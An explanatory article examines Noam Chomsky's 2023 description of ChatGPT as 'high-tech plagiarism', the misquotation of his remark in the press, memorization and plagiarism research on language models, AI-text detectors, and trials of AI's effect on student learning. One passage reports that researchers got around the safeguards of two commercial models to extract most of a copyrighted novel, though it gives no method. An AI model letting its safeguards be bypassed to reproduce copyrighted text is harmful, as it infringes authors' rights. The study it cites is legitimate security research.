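# Chomsky's description of ChatGPT as "high-tech plagiarism" in education

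## What did Chomsky say about ChatGPT, and why?

In early 2023 the American linguist Noam Chomsky told a small YouTube channel about teaching that ChatGPT was "basically high-tech plagiarism" and that students who use it are avoiding learning. Chomsky, then 94, had spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he argued that people are born with a capacity for grammar. He had also lectured for years on the purpose of education. Newspapers and websites from India to Zimbabwe repeated his remark, and it became part of arguments about cheating and, later, about whether we can learn anything about human language from such programs.

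### ChatGPT and the student essay

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. *Chatgpt-4* (Peters, 2023) reports that it had an estimated 100 million active users by January, which made it the fastest-growing app up to then. ChatGPT answers typed questions and instructions in fluent prose, so a student could paste in an essay question and hand in the response.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the model takes a passage written by a person and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the parameters encode a great many patterns, including spelling, grammar, how a book review opens,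 and which objections tend to follow which claims. The psychologist Steven Pinker, talking to Harvard's Gazette, put the scale at half a trillion words of text and 100 billion parameters, and said he was surprised that such a system could write the Gettysburg Address in the style of Donald Trump. OpenAI then trained the model further to hold a conversation, partly on sample answers and partly by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters preferred.

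ChatGPT writes by computing probabilities for the next word, picking one of the likelier candidates, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text. In early 2023 it consulted no documents while doing this. *ChatGPT in society*, an article on the program's social effects, points out that ChatGPT does not piece together excerpts from earlier works, which is why plagiarism detectors miss its essays.

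Six days after ChatGPT's release, The Atlantic published *Will ChatGPT Kill the Student Essay?* (Marche, 2022). Marche, a former professor, called the undergraduate essay "the center of humanistic pedagogy for generations" and expected the whole tradition to break down. He expected universities to take ten years to react: two for students to work out the technology, three for professors to notice, and five for administrators to decide what to do. Some professors noticed sooner. That same December, Darren Hick of Furman University caught a student who had used ChatGPT for a final paper on a philosophical paradox, failed the student and reported the case to the dean, according to Gizmodo. Stuart Selber, who teaches English at Penn State, was less alarmed, remarking that something is supposed to take down higher education every year or two.

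Using ChatGPT for an assignment was already cheating under most universities' rules. The historian Bret Devereaux wrote in the blog post *Collections* (2023) that practically every university honor code forbids unauthorized help, which includes having a chatbot write any part of an assignment. Several institutions still brought in new rules. Los Angeles schools blocked ChatGPT within a month of its release. New York City's schools followed in January 2023 but lifted their ban that May, and David Banks, who ran them, attributed the original decision to "knee-jerk fear". Sciences Po, the Paris university, forbade students to use ChatGPT for written work "without transparent referencing", except under a teacher's supervision, and threatened to exclude offenders from all French higher education. The Standard, a Zimbabwean newspaper, reported that the university did not explain how it would catch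 them. Three institutions in Bangalore banned the program, according to The Free Press Journal's *Noam Chomsky gives his verdict on OpenAI's ChatGPT*, while the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay planned a committee.

Sciences Po said it was particularly worried about plagiarism, and the University of Hong Kong announced in February that it would treat unapproved use of ChatGPT as plagiarism. Chomsky's word was therefore less unusual than it may sound now, though his reasons for using it were different.

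### The interview

Thijmen Sprakel, an educator and the editor of EduKitchen, interviewed Chomsky. The video's title, "Chomsky on ChatGPT, Education, Russia and the unvaccinated", reflects the range of topics they discussed. The fullest transcription of Chomsky's answer about ChatGPT is in an unsigned blog post, *Noam Chomsky on ChatGPT*.

EduKitchen put the interview online between January 1 and February 13, 2023. The blog post dates the video to 2023, and two Indian outlets, Business Today (Dhanrajani, 2023, *'High-tech plagiarism'*) and The Free Press Journal, ran stories about it on February 13. Sprakel may have recorded it somewhat earlier, though not before ChatGPT existed. Published accounts do not say which day the interview was recorded or uploaded, and February 2023 is the date of the press coverage, not necessarily of the interview. Chomsky's New York Times essay on ChatGPT, written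 with two co-authors, came out in March.

Chomsky began by saying that ChatGPT had nothing to do with education, "except undermining it". He then called it "high-tech plagiarism". His only argument for the label was that the system "accesses an astronomical amount of data, finds regularities and then strings them together", producing something that looks more or less like what a person could have written on the topic.

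Chomsky's short argument has a gap. He reasonably describes training as finding regularities, but a regularity is different from a passage of text, and nobody owns the fact that book reviews tend to open with the author's name. Plagiarism means presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own without credit. To show that ChatGPT does this, Chomsky needs a further premise, which he did not supply. It might be that prose assembled entirely from other people's writing habits, with no thought behind it, takes something from those people. His word "accesses" also suggests that the program fetches texts when someone asks it a question, which ChatGPT did not do at that time.

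It is also unclear whether Chomsky is accusing ChatGPT or the students who use it. In the transcription he says that ChatGPT itself is plagiarism. Within two sentences, though, he is talking about students who plagiarize the essays their university departments require. Professors have had software to catch copied essays for years, and he says that catching them will now be harder because plagiarizing has become easier. This is "about the only contribution to education" he can think of. Marshall (2023), an article on the website Open Culture with almost the same title as the blog post, adopts the second reading without comment, saying that Chomsky regards the *use* of ChatGPT as high-tech plagiarism. The two charges need different evidence, because a student who signs a machine's essay is passing off words that are not the student's own, wherever they came from, but whether ChatGPT itself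 plagiarizes depends on what is in its output.

Chomsky called using ChatGPT "just a way of avoiding learning" and said that students "learn absolutely nothing from this", as quoted in *"ChatGPT is High Tech Plagiarism; It Undermines Education," Says Noam Chomsky* (2023), a short notice from Dawson College in Montreal. The second claim is a strong one, plausible mainly for the case he seems to have had in mind, in which the program writes the essay and the student hands it in. The passages quoted in the press do not address students who ask ChatGPT to explain a theorem or criticize a draft.

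But he blamed the educational system rather than students. If they turn to such a tool by instinct, he took that as "a sign that the educational system is failing". When a school doesn't interest or challenge students, or make them want to learn, he expected that "they'll find ways out". He compared ChatGPT with the phones that students chat on during class. A teacher can ban iPhones, he said, or make the class interesting, and he clearly preferred the second. New York and Los Angeles had just blocked ChatGPT, and his comparison is an argument against relying on such bans, though he may not have had those cities in mind.

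His other example was a college chemistry course he had to take in 1945. It bored him, so he skipped the classes and passed using a friend's notes. The story illustrates his point about boredom well and makes the rest of his remarks hard to read as contempt for students. It fits less well with the claim that they learn nothing, since he presumably had to read the notes and learn some chemistry to pass, which a student who gets a finished essay from ChatGPT doesn't have to do.

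Chomsky contrasted the chemistry course with MIT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is "high-tech plagiarism" for lazy learners, says Noam Chomsky* reports him saying that students there pursued their subjects out of interest and that plagiarism was not an issue. My Modern Met's *Noam Chomsky Says ChatGPT Is a Form of "High-Tech Plagiarism"* reports that he was confident they would not have used AI for their coursework either. MIT is highly selective and many of its students already love their subject when they arrive, so their behavior is weak evidence of what better teaching would do for a bored sixteen-year-old. Chomsky had also retired from MIT in 2002, two decades before ChatGPT was released.

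Chomsky said that most schools, unlike MIT, teach to the test by organizing lessons around exam scores. This kind of schooling, he said, was already "ridiculed during the Enlightenment". In his account, testing bores students, and bored students avoid the work with whatever shortcut is at hand, which was a friend's notes in 1945 and a chatbot in 2023. If he is right, catching more cheats will not help much, since the students will still be bored. He proposed making education programs interesting, but in the reported remarks he did not explain how a school with thirty pupils to a class and state exams to prepare for would do this.

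The last part of Chomsky's answer is about linguistics, not schools. He said that systems like ChatGPT have "absolutely no value" for understanding language or cognition, and that we learn no more about either from them than from plagiarism. His reason was that they perform just as well on "impossible languages" as on real ones. Impossible languages are invented ones whose rules no child could acquire in the normal way. He compared the systems to a periodic table that lists all the possible and impossible elements without distinguishing between them. This claim can be judged separately from his others, since ChatGPT could be worthless as a theory of grammar and still be a decent tutor, or the reverse.

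Chomsky then said that these systems "may have some value for some things", though it was "not obvious what". In the transcription, this remark comes directly after the mention of the periodic table and is about the systems in general. Marshall moved it up next to the remark about detecting plagiarism, where it reads as a grudging concession about education.

### How the remark spread

Few of the people who repeated the phrase seem to have got it from the video. The main source was Marshall's article, which called the interview new. My Modern Met credited Open Culture at the end of its piece, and a blog at Lancaster University summarized the article in a few lines and linked to it. The quotations changed slightly as they were repeated. Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT is "Basically High-Tech Plagiarism" and "A Way to Avoiding Learning"* quotes Chomsky as calling the students' behavior "a symptom"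 of failing schools, where Marshall has "a sign", and refers to the students as children.

Business Today made a worse error when it wrongly quoted Chomsky as saying that "the college essay died years ago" and that it is "a mug's game" in which a student sends in a jumble of words and calls it a paper. Both lines come from *Words, Words, Words*, an essay in The American Scholar in which Robert Zaretsky, who teaches at the University of Houston, was replying to Marche. Marshall quoted them right after discussing Chomsky and credited Zaretsky, then ended with his own suggestion that if the essay is beyond saving, ChatGPT may finally get it replaced by something more interesting. Dhanrajani attributed both Zaretsky's lines and Marshall's ending to Chomsky. Two Zimbabwean papers, The Standard and NewsDay, ran an identical article that did the same in much the same sentences. Because these articles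 copy one mistake, they are not independent evidence that Chomsky said any of this.

As a result, Chomsky appears to contradict himself. In the same article, he hopes that ChatGPT will bring about something better than the essay and says he can think of nothing it contributes except plagiarism. Zaretsky's diagnosis also differs from his. Chomsky thought that interesting teaching would regain students' interest, but Zaretsky argues in *Words, Words, Words* that students live in a largely "post-literate" world and have no desire to learn to write. Zaretsky expects most of them to scorn even livelier formats, such as drafting essays in class.

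The headlines were also misleading. Most led with plagiarism, and The Decoder's added "lazy learners", which matches nothing it quotes from Chomsky and doesn't fit his cheerful account of skipping chemistry. Anyone who read only the headlines would have taken him for an old professor scolding the young, but the articles usually included his criticism of schools further down. Business Today kept it, along with some misattributions, and The Free Press Journal put the failure of the education system directly under its headline.

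Chomsky's claim about language was reported worst. He argued that a system that learns possible and impossible languages equally well cannot explain why human beings speak only the possible ones. Marshall left this out, so the articles that drew on Marshall lacked it too. The Decoder did mention that the systems also work for "fantasy languages", but took this as a hint that they may not understand the world, rather than as a point about grammar.

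## Is text written by a language model plagiarism?

Chomsky left it unclear whether he was accusing the program or the student, and either charge can be true without the other. A model might reproduce half a page of a textbook for someone who is just curious and won't hand anything in. Or a student might hand in an essay that a model wrote without copying anyone.

### An essay that matches nothing

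Suppose a student pastes the essay question "Was the French Revolution avoidable?" into a chatbot and submits its 1,500-word answer unchanged. No sentence in the answer matches any existing document. Whether this is plagiarism depends on the university's definition.

Writing Commons' *Plagiarism*, a page in an online writing guide, gives three traditional definitions: theft of words, theft of ideas and failure to cite. The essay is not theft of words, since by assumption nobody wrote those sentences before. Theft of ideas is harder to rule out. Most of what a chatbot writes about the Revolution (bread prices, the royal debt) is common knowledge among historians, but the essay could also restate one historian's distinctive thesis, and a student who has read none of the literature wouldn't notice. The student certainly failed to credit the chatbot, but it is debatable whether a chatbot is a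 source in the usual sense, because a citation normally points to something the reader can look up.

Paulson (2026), a computer scientist at Cambridge, writes in *Plagiarism in the age of AI* that plagiarism generally means using "another person's work" without acknowledgement and passing it off as your own. Read literally, this definition doesn't cover the essay either, because a chatbot isn't a person. Paulson also counts taking answers from the website Stack Exchange as plagiarism, but people wrote those answers. If a university drops the words "another person's" and keeps the part about passing work off as your own, the definition covers the essay.

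Many universities describe plagiarism as a kind of theft. Faerber, in *Plagiarism, Theft, and Truth*, points out that using text from a machine arguably harms no other person in the way that theft does, so the old definitions fit it badly. OpenAI's terms of use also give users whatever rights the company has in the output, so a student may argue that they own the essay and therefore cannot have plagiarized it.

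That argument works only against the definition of plagiarism as theft. A student who pays a ghostwriter for an essay may own it too, and the ghostwriter agreed to the deal, yet universities punish students who buy essays. Ownership determines who may copy or sell a text, but a teacher wants to know who wrote it, because the essay is supposed to show what the student can do. The law article *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* similarly separates copyright infringement, plagiarism and bad scholarship (such as not verifying one's assertions), and argues that rules should deal with each separately. The essay on the Revolution probably doesn't infringe anyone's copyright, but it is dishonest about where it came from, and it is bad scholarship if the student checked none of it.

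Ghostwriting is therefore the more accurate word for what the student did. It is also more practical, because a teacher who alleges plagiarism may be asked what the student plagiarised from, and in this case has no answer. News For Wombats' *Our AI policy* (2026) reproduces one academic department's policy on theses, which bars students from having a chatbot write any part of a thesis or correct a whole section, on the principle that "students are responsible for their own words". Students may use a tool that suggests changes to single sentences, provided they accept or reject each change and declare the use.

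### Proposals to revise the category

Some specialists in academic integrity doubt that universities can keep drawing such lines. Eaton (2026), of the University of Calgary, argues in *Postplagiarism and the Remaking of Education, 2000 to 2050* that people and machines now write together so routinely that searching for purely human text is futile. Eaton calls this period "postplagiarism" and expects mixed human and AI writing to become the norm. In Eaton's view, inherited definitions of plagiarism need rethinking, but crediting the people we learn from still matters, and writers remain accountable for work they offload to a machine.

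Unlike most of Chomsky's supposed critics, Eaton was answering him directly. When asked about the interview in early 2023, Eaton at first declined to comment. After Chomsky's New York Times essay that March, Eaton disagreed in print with the claim that model output is nothing more than high-tech plagiarism, and suggested that definitions of plagiarism based on cutting and pasting may soon be obsolete. The point about definitions is a fair objection to many university rulebooks, but less clearly one to Chomsky, who never said that ChatGPT cuts and pastes.

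In *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, Çelik (2026), who teaches English at Balikesir University in Turkey, recalls that universities used to punish "patchwriting", in which a student copies a source and lightly changes the words, although research had found that nearly every novice writer goes through this stage. International students, most of whom write in a second language, are reported for misconduct two to three times as often as domestic students despite similar rates of actual misconduct. Çelik expects AI rules to repeat these mistakes. A seemingly neutral rule that permits AI for brainstorming but not for producing text places little burden on native speakers and a heavy one on people for whom producing the sentences is the hard part. Çelik concludes that teachers should look at a student's judgment and at how the work came about instead of asking "whose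 words are these?"

This argument is persuasive for a student who drafts an argument and has a chatbot fix the English. It doesn't justify the essay on the Revolution, in which the student wrote nothing. Çelik explicitly does not defend generating whole essays, and Eaton has written that outsourcing academic work was never acceptable, whether a person or a machine does it. The dispute is therefore about how to treat writing that is partly human and partly AI, and students seem divided about that. Kumar surveyed 581 students in five English-speaking countries for *Understanding PSE students' reactions to the postplagiarism concept*. About 93 percent acknowledged that such mixed writing is becoming normal, but about 66 percent resisted the framework's position on the distinction between human and machine text.

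### How much do models copy?

Whether the program itself copies text is a factual question, and researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on it. A language model learns patterns from its training text, and a passage that appears there often enough is itself a pattern. If the model predicts each next word of the passage well enough, it can reproduce the passage, which researchers call memorization.

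Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, measured how much text from books they could extract from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, then counted only long stretches that matched the book nearly word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 produced 70.3 percent. The researchers first had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Claude then produced 95.8 percent of the novel, while GPT-4.1 produced 4 percent, stopping at the end of the first chapter. Most of their experiments on books in copyright recovered 10 percent or less, even though they had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorized heavily.

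This result shows that models can retain actual texts as well as general regularities. But it is close to a worst case, because the researchers already had the beginning of a famous book and were trying to get the rest. A student who gives a model an essay question isn't trying to reproduce an existing text.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots 3,696 everyday writing tasks, including student essay prompts, and searched ten terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters (eight or nine words). These matches made up 7 to 15 percent of the output, depending on the model. Many were stock phrases that anyone might write. Memorization also contributed, because news articles written by the models overlapped with the web almost twice as much when the training data covered the event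 as when the event happened later. Only about 2.5 percent of the outputs contained a match of at least 100 characters.

Aerni and colleagues also checked human writing for comparison. For short stories and explanations of a topic, the typical human text contained no match, while the typical output of some models was several percent matched text. For film reviews, however, the human average was above 7 percent because a few reviewers had copied other reviews wholesale.

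Both teams worked without the companies' training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, used three open models whose complete training text is public, so they could check every output against it. They counted copied runs of at least 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When they prompted with everyday sentences, under 1 percent of outputs contained such a run. The share rose to between 1.4 and 2.8 percent with sentences close in subject to the training text, and to between 9 and 13.6 percent with the actual opening of a training document. These models lacked the further training that makes a chatbot, so the rates may not carry over to ChatGPT. Still, both this study and the chatbot study suggest that an ordinary request rarely produces a long copied passage.

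Someone can also plagiarize an idea without copying a sentence, and the evidence on this supports Chomsky better. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts on language technology to examine 50 AI-written research proposals and papers, presume plagiarism, and look for the source. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method corresponds point by point to one or two earlier papers). Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and wrote to the earlier papers' authors to check. They found that 24 percent of the documents were plagiarized, or 36 percent including cases where the authors couldn't be reached. One proposal took its method from a published paper and renamed the parts, so that a "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph", and specialists who had read it in an earlier study didn't notice.

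Telling experts to assume plagiarism will produce some false alarms, and in four cases the original authors lowered the score by two points or more. The 24 percent figure includes those corrections. A bigger weakness is that the experts examined no proposals by human researchers. Plenty of those also turn out to resemble a paper the writer had missed, so we can't tell from this study whether the model was worse than a graduate student. The 36 proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated themselves came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Even so, a dozen confirmed cases in 50 is a lot, and none of the documents credited its source.

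### A result that nobody had

In October 2026 two computer scientists published an algorithm that a model cannot have copied, because nobody had found it before. The algorithm solves two old problems faster than many specialists thought possible. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. The textbook methods take about *n*² steps for the first and *n*³ for the second. Decades of work had yielded only savings too small to change these exponents. Researchers adopted the hypothesis that nobody could lower them, and used it to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

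Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is tiny, since the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2 percent for a billion numbers, before counting any overhead. The result matters because the hypotheses held that the exponents could not be lowered.

An employee at Anthropic asked an internal research model, a version of Claude, to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem. The model instead discovered the algorithm, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended it, and Claude verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

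Known methods reduce both problems to computing some of the entries in the product of two tables of numbers, one with *N* rows and *D* columns, the other with *D* rows and *N* columns, where *D* is much smaller than *N*. The product has *N*² entries, but only about *N*²/√*D* of them are needed. Computing each of those separately takes *D* multiplications, or about *N*²√*D* in total. A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 computes the whole product in slightly more than *N*² steps. The new algorithm follows Coppersmith's method but skips operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. This reduces the total to about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps, fewer than it would take to write out the full product.

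A defender of Chomsky could point out that the ingredients are old. Coppersmith's method and the identity by Arnold Schönhage on which it rests both date back more than forty years. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), who found a different fast algorithm for 3SUM within weeks, describe the key step as a modification of known techniques. That is true, but mathematicians normally work by adapting known methods with credit, and if that counted as plagiarism, so would most of mathematics. The modification also wasn't obvious, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

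So these systems can do more than reproduce what people have already written. But one success by a research model in 2026 doesn't show how often model output is new, or that ChatGPT could do anything similar when Chomsky spoke. It also doesn't change the fact that the renamed methods Gupta and Pruthi found were borrowed.

It doesn't help the student either. Alman and Vassilevska Williams state in their abstract that Claude discovered the algorithm. If they had left that out, they would have deceived every reader about who found it, even though nobody could have found an earlier text that matched. The same is true of the essay on the French Revolution, however original it is. One difference is that computer scientists wanted the algorithm regardless of who found it, whereas a history teacher doesn't particularly need another essay on the Revolution and set the assignment so that the student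 would write one.

### Is it harder to catch?

Chomsky predicted that plagiarism would become harder to detect. Universities mostly relied on text-matching software, which compares an essay with web pages, articles and earlier student papers and reports the share that matches. In an early test, *Will ChatGPT get you caught?*, Khalil and Er (2023) had ChatGPT write 50 essays of about 500 words each, then checked half with Turnitin and half with its sister product iThenticate. The average similarity was 13.72 percent in Turnitin and 8.76 percent in iThenticate, and 40 of the 50 essays scored below 20 percent, a level that Khalil and Er considered acceptable. The highest score, 64 percent, was for an essay on the laws of physics, where there are few ways to word Newton's laws.

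Chomsky's prediction was right, then, but it is hard to square with his label of "high-tech plagiarism", because Turnitin would have detected ordinary plagiarism more easily. But text-matching software also misses borrowed ideas, so a low score doesn't prove originality. Gupta and Pruthi had a model paraphrase existing papers and submitted 36 of the results to Turnitin, which identified none of the sources.

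Khalil and Er also asked ChatGPT whether a chatbot had written each of the 50 essays, all of which ChatGPT had generated. It said yes to 46. A program that always answered yes would have scored 50 out of 50, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT can tell chatbot essays from human ones.

An AI-text detector estimates from a text's style whether a model wrote it. OpenAI released one on January 31, 2023. By OpenAI's own figures, it labeled 26 percent of AI-written texts as likely AI-written and wrongly gave that label to 9 percent of human-written ones. At those rates, in a class of 100 where 20 students had used ChatGPT, it would on average flag about five of the 20 who had used it and seven of the 80 who had not. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because of its low accuracy.

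Other detectors stayed on sale. Çelik cites two evaluations from 2023, one of which found that no detector reached 80 percent accuracy. In the other, detectors misclassified more than half of the genuine essays by non-native speakers of English but classified those by native speakers almost perfectly, apparently because they treated limited vocabulary and predictable sentences as signs of machine writing. Detectors have changed since, so these figures are poor evidence about the products of 2026. A more lasting problem is that a teacher can't check a detector's score the way they can check a text match, by opening the source and comparing the passages. An accused student can only deny the charge, because the teacher has no evidence to show beyond the score.

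By 2026 detection tools were also competing with tools that disguise AI-written work. Infobae's *Las trampas de los estudiantes se están volviendo imposibles de detectar* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report by Dana Goldstein, describes companies that advertise on social media to students who want to hide their use of AI. Some firms sell detectors to schools and writing tools to students. Because detectors sometimes flag legitimate work, honest students often pay $10 to $20 a month for premium tools too. Jenny Maxwell, head of education at the company that makes Grammarly, called the race ultimately a dead end and urged teachers to accept that people will write with AI. Her employer sells AI writing help, so it stands to benefit if they do. Eaton, who has no such product to sell, agrees that detection has failed to do what it was meant to do.

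Teachers can instead question students about their work. In Paulson's department at Cambridge, students have long had to discuss their programming assignments in a short interview, on the theory that those who didn't write the code won't know anything about it. This tests directly for ghostwriting and works the same way whether the code came from a friend, a website or a chatbot. It takes staff time, which is presumably why universities bought software. A student who studied a chatbot's program closely enough could pass the interview, but would have learned some of what the assignment was meant to teach.

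## Do students who use ChatGPT avoid learning?

Unlike Chomsky, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended AI in the classroom, though he was not answering him. Discussing the school bans in January 2023, Altman said "we adapted to calculators and changed what we tested for in math class". He called generated text a more extreme case, with more extreme benefits, according to Gizmodo's *The CEO Behind ChatGPT Says Schools Need to Get Over Their Cheating*. The Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* reports that he made the comparison again at Harvard in May 2024, calling ChatGPT "a calculator for words" and predicting that "writing a paper the old-fashioned way is not going to be the thing".

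In December 2022, Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, wrote on Twitter that "AI has basically ruined homework", according to WHYY's *A new AI chatbot might do your homework for you*. But in an interview carried by WCMU (2022), he also called ChatGPT a "general companion for all kinds of purposes", able to find and explain an error in a student's code. The next month he required his students to use it, though he admitted to KSJD's *How to stop worrying and love or at least live with ChatGPT* (2023) that he probably couldn't have stopped them. In his course policy, which Michigan Public (2023) describes, he called using AI an "emerging skill" and told students to check its results against other sources.

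The student in Mollick's example has already written some code and wants to know what is wrong with it, so the example isn't really a counterexample to Chomsky's claim. Altman's comparison goes further because it covers the essay itself.

### The calculator and the essay

A calculator takes over one step of a problem. A student working out how long a ball takes to fall from a roof can use one to find the square root, but still has to choose the equation, put in the right numbers and notice that four hours can't be the answer. A student who pastes an essay question into ChatGPT hands over every step, including deciding what to argue. Schools also generally teach children to add before letting them use a calculator, so comparing ChatGPT to a calculator supports rules about when to allow it at least as well as it supports allowing it everywhere.

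The historian Bret Devereaux argued in *Collections* that students who let ChatGPT write their essays cheat themselves out of the chance to learn. He sets essays partly to make students think about a question, such as whether Alexander the Great deserves his title, and partly to teach them the essay form. His main aim is to give them practice at developing an idea, supporting it with evidence and communicating it to someone else, which they will need to do even in jobs where nobody writes essays. He compared himself to a smith who has apprentices forge nails to teach them how to forge, not because he wants the nails, which will be bad.

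Part of Devereaux's case is out of date. He argued that essay writing wasn't like spinning by hand, which machines made obsolete, because ChatGPT could not do the thinking. When he asked it about Roman military success, he counted 38 factual claims, of which 24 were simply wrong. But a model has since discovered an algorithm that specialists had failed to find for decades, so teachers can no longer use the claim that no machine can think for students as a reason to learn to think. The nail argument needs a different reason, and Mollick's policy supplies one: someone who has never built an argument will struggle to check a chatbot's.

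### Taking the chatbot away

Researchers can test whether students learn less with ChatGPT by letting some of them use it and then examining everyone without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. It was a randomized trial, an experiment that assigns people to conditions by chance. One group practiced math problems with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only textbooks and notes.

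Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the GPT Base group did 48 percent better than the control group during practice but 17 percent worse on the exam, which students took without help. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students copied the chatbot's answers, even wrong ones, and misjudged how much they had learned. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said that students tend to use such tools "as an answer machine".

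GPT Tutor removed the harm. Students who used it scored more than twice as well as the control group during practice, but about the same on the exam. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a course on mathematical proof, where a chatbot raised homework scores for whichever group had it but did not raise either group's exam scores.

A Harvard study found the opposite. Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a purpose-built AI tutor with active-learning classes, in which students work through problems instead of listening to a lecture. According to *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), first-year physics students learned more with the tutor, and in less time. The result is impressive because an active class is a tougher comparison than a textbook, but Harvard physics students are not typical teenagers.

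Other specially built or carefully supervised tutors have done well too. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a team from Google and the learning company Eedi tested Google's tutoring model on 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. The pupils later solved 66.2 percent of new problems, compared with 60.7 percent for pupils who had only human tutors. But expert tutors checked every message before it was sent, so the trial doesn't show how the model would perform unsupervised. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equivalent gains from an hour of AI or human tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. It counted gains as equivalent if they differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread.

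Chomsky was talking about students writing essays with an ordinary chatbot, which none of these trials asked anyone to do. Contractor and Reyes (2026) came much closer in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 Middlebury College undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it, and randomly assigned who could use ChatGPT. Everyone then took a test without help. About a week later, they returned for another test and another essay, both unannounced and also done without help.

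Students without AI got 56.3 percent of the first test right. Access to AI added 7.2 points, or 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average student above about 61 percent of the group. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time, so the lasting gain is likely but not certain. Graders also gave somewhat higher ratings to the AI group's second essays, which students wrote without AI.

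Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often. Leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. Many of those experiments used specially designed tutors. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines ten studies and finds a smaller average gain of 0.14, with a range from −0.18 to 0.47, so AI could have harmed or helped learning. But on the whole, letting students use AI does not stop them from learning.

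### Who does the thinking?

Students used the same program in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Contractor and Reyes read the students' ChatGPT conversations and found that 61 percent of users had it help them with their work, mostly by explaining concepts. Another 9 percent had it do the work for them, and 27 percent did both.

The students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in the best first essays, 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, writing alone, they had lost the whole advantage, and their test scores were 0.24 standard deviations below the control group's. The students who had asked for explanations were still 0.24 above the control group. But only about six students, 9 percent of the users, had ChatGPT do the work, and they chose to use it that way, so they may have been less interested from the start.

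Experiments that steer students toward one way of using AI avoid that problem. Contractor and Reyes found six of these experiments, which used methods such as prompting the AI to withhold answers or requiring students to take notes. In four, students steered toward doing their own thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. The other two found no clear gain in what students knew.

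Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a simple model. A student divides effort between research and writing. Both add to what the student knows, and writing also produces the essay. Students care to varying degrees about knowledge and the essay's quality, and weigh both against the effort. If a chatbot explains things, each minute of research teaches more and becomes more worthwhile. If it writes the essay, the quality no longer depends on anything the student does, so a student who was working for the grade has no reason to research or write. Before ChatGPT, even students who cared only about grades had to learn something to get them.

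This also explains why Bastani's results differ from Kestin's. GPT Base would give a student the answer, and many students took it. The Harvard tutor was built to teach, and its users were highly motivated. *A Preliminary Set of Principles to Support Learning* applies the underlying idea to chemistry and other sciences: learners have to construct knowledge for themselves, and AI makes it easy to skip the effort this takes.

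Outside the laboratory, students can also use AI to finish sooner, which the Middlebury experiment largely prevented by fixing the time. Strömberg and his colleagues followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China for up to 30 months. After six months of using AI, students' homework scores had risen by 18 percent and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 percent. About 81 percent of the AI users appeared to be outsourcing their homework, finishing it faster than the fastest students without AI, and they accounted for most of the drop in exam scores. Scores fell little among users who spent as long on homework as everyone else.

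The drop is large, around 0.7 standard deviations of the scores within a single subject, enough to move an average student down to about the 24th percentile. The study wasn't randomized, and it relies on students' own reports of when they started using AI. Strömberg and colleagues compare each student's change in scores with the change among students who never adopted AI, which removes any fixed difference between the two groups but not the effect of a student losing interest in school and taking up AI at the same time. The drop seems to be shrinking, from about 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent by June 2025.

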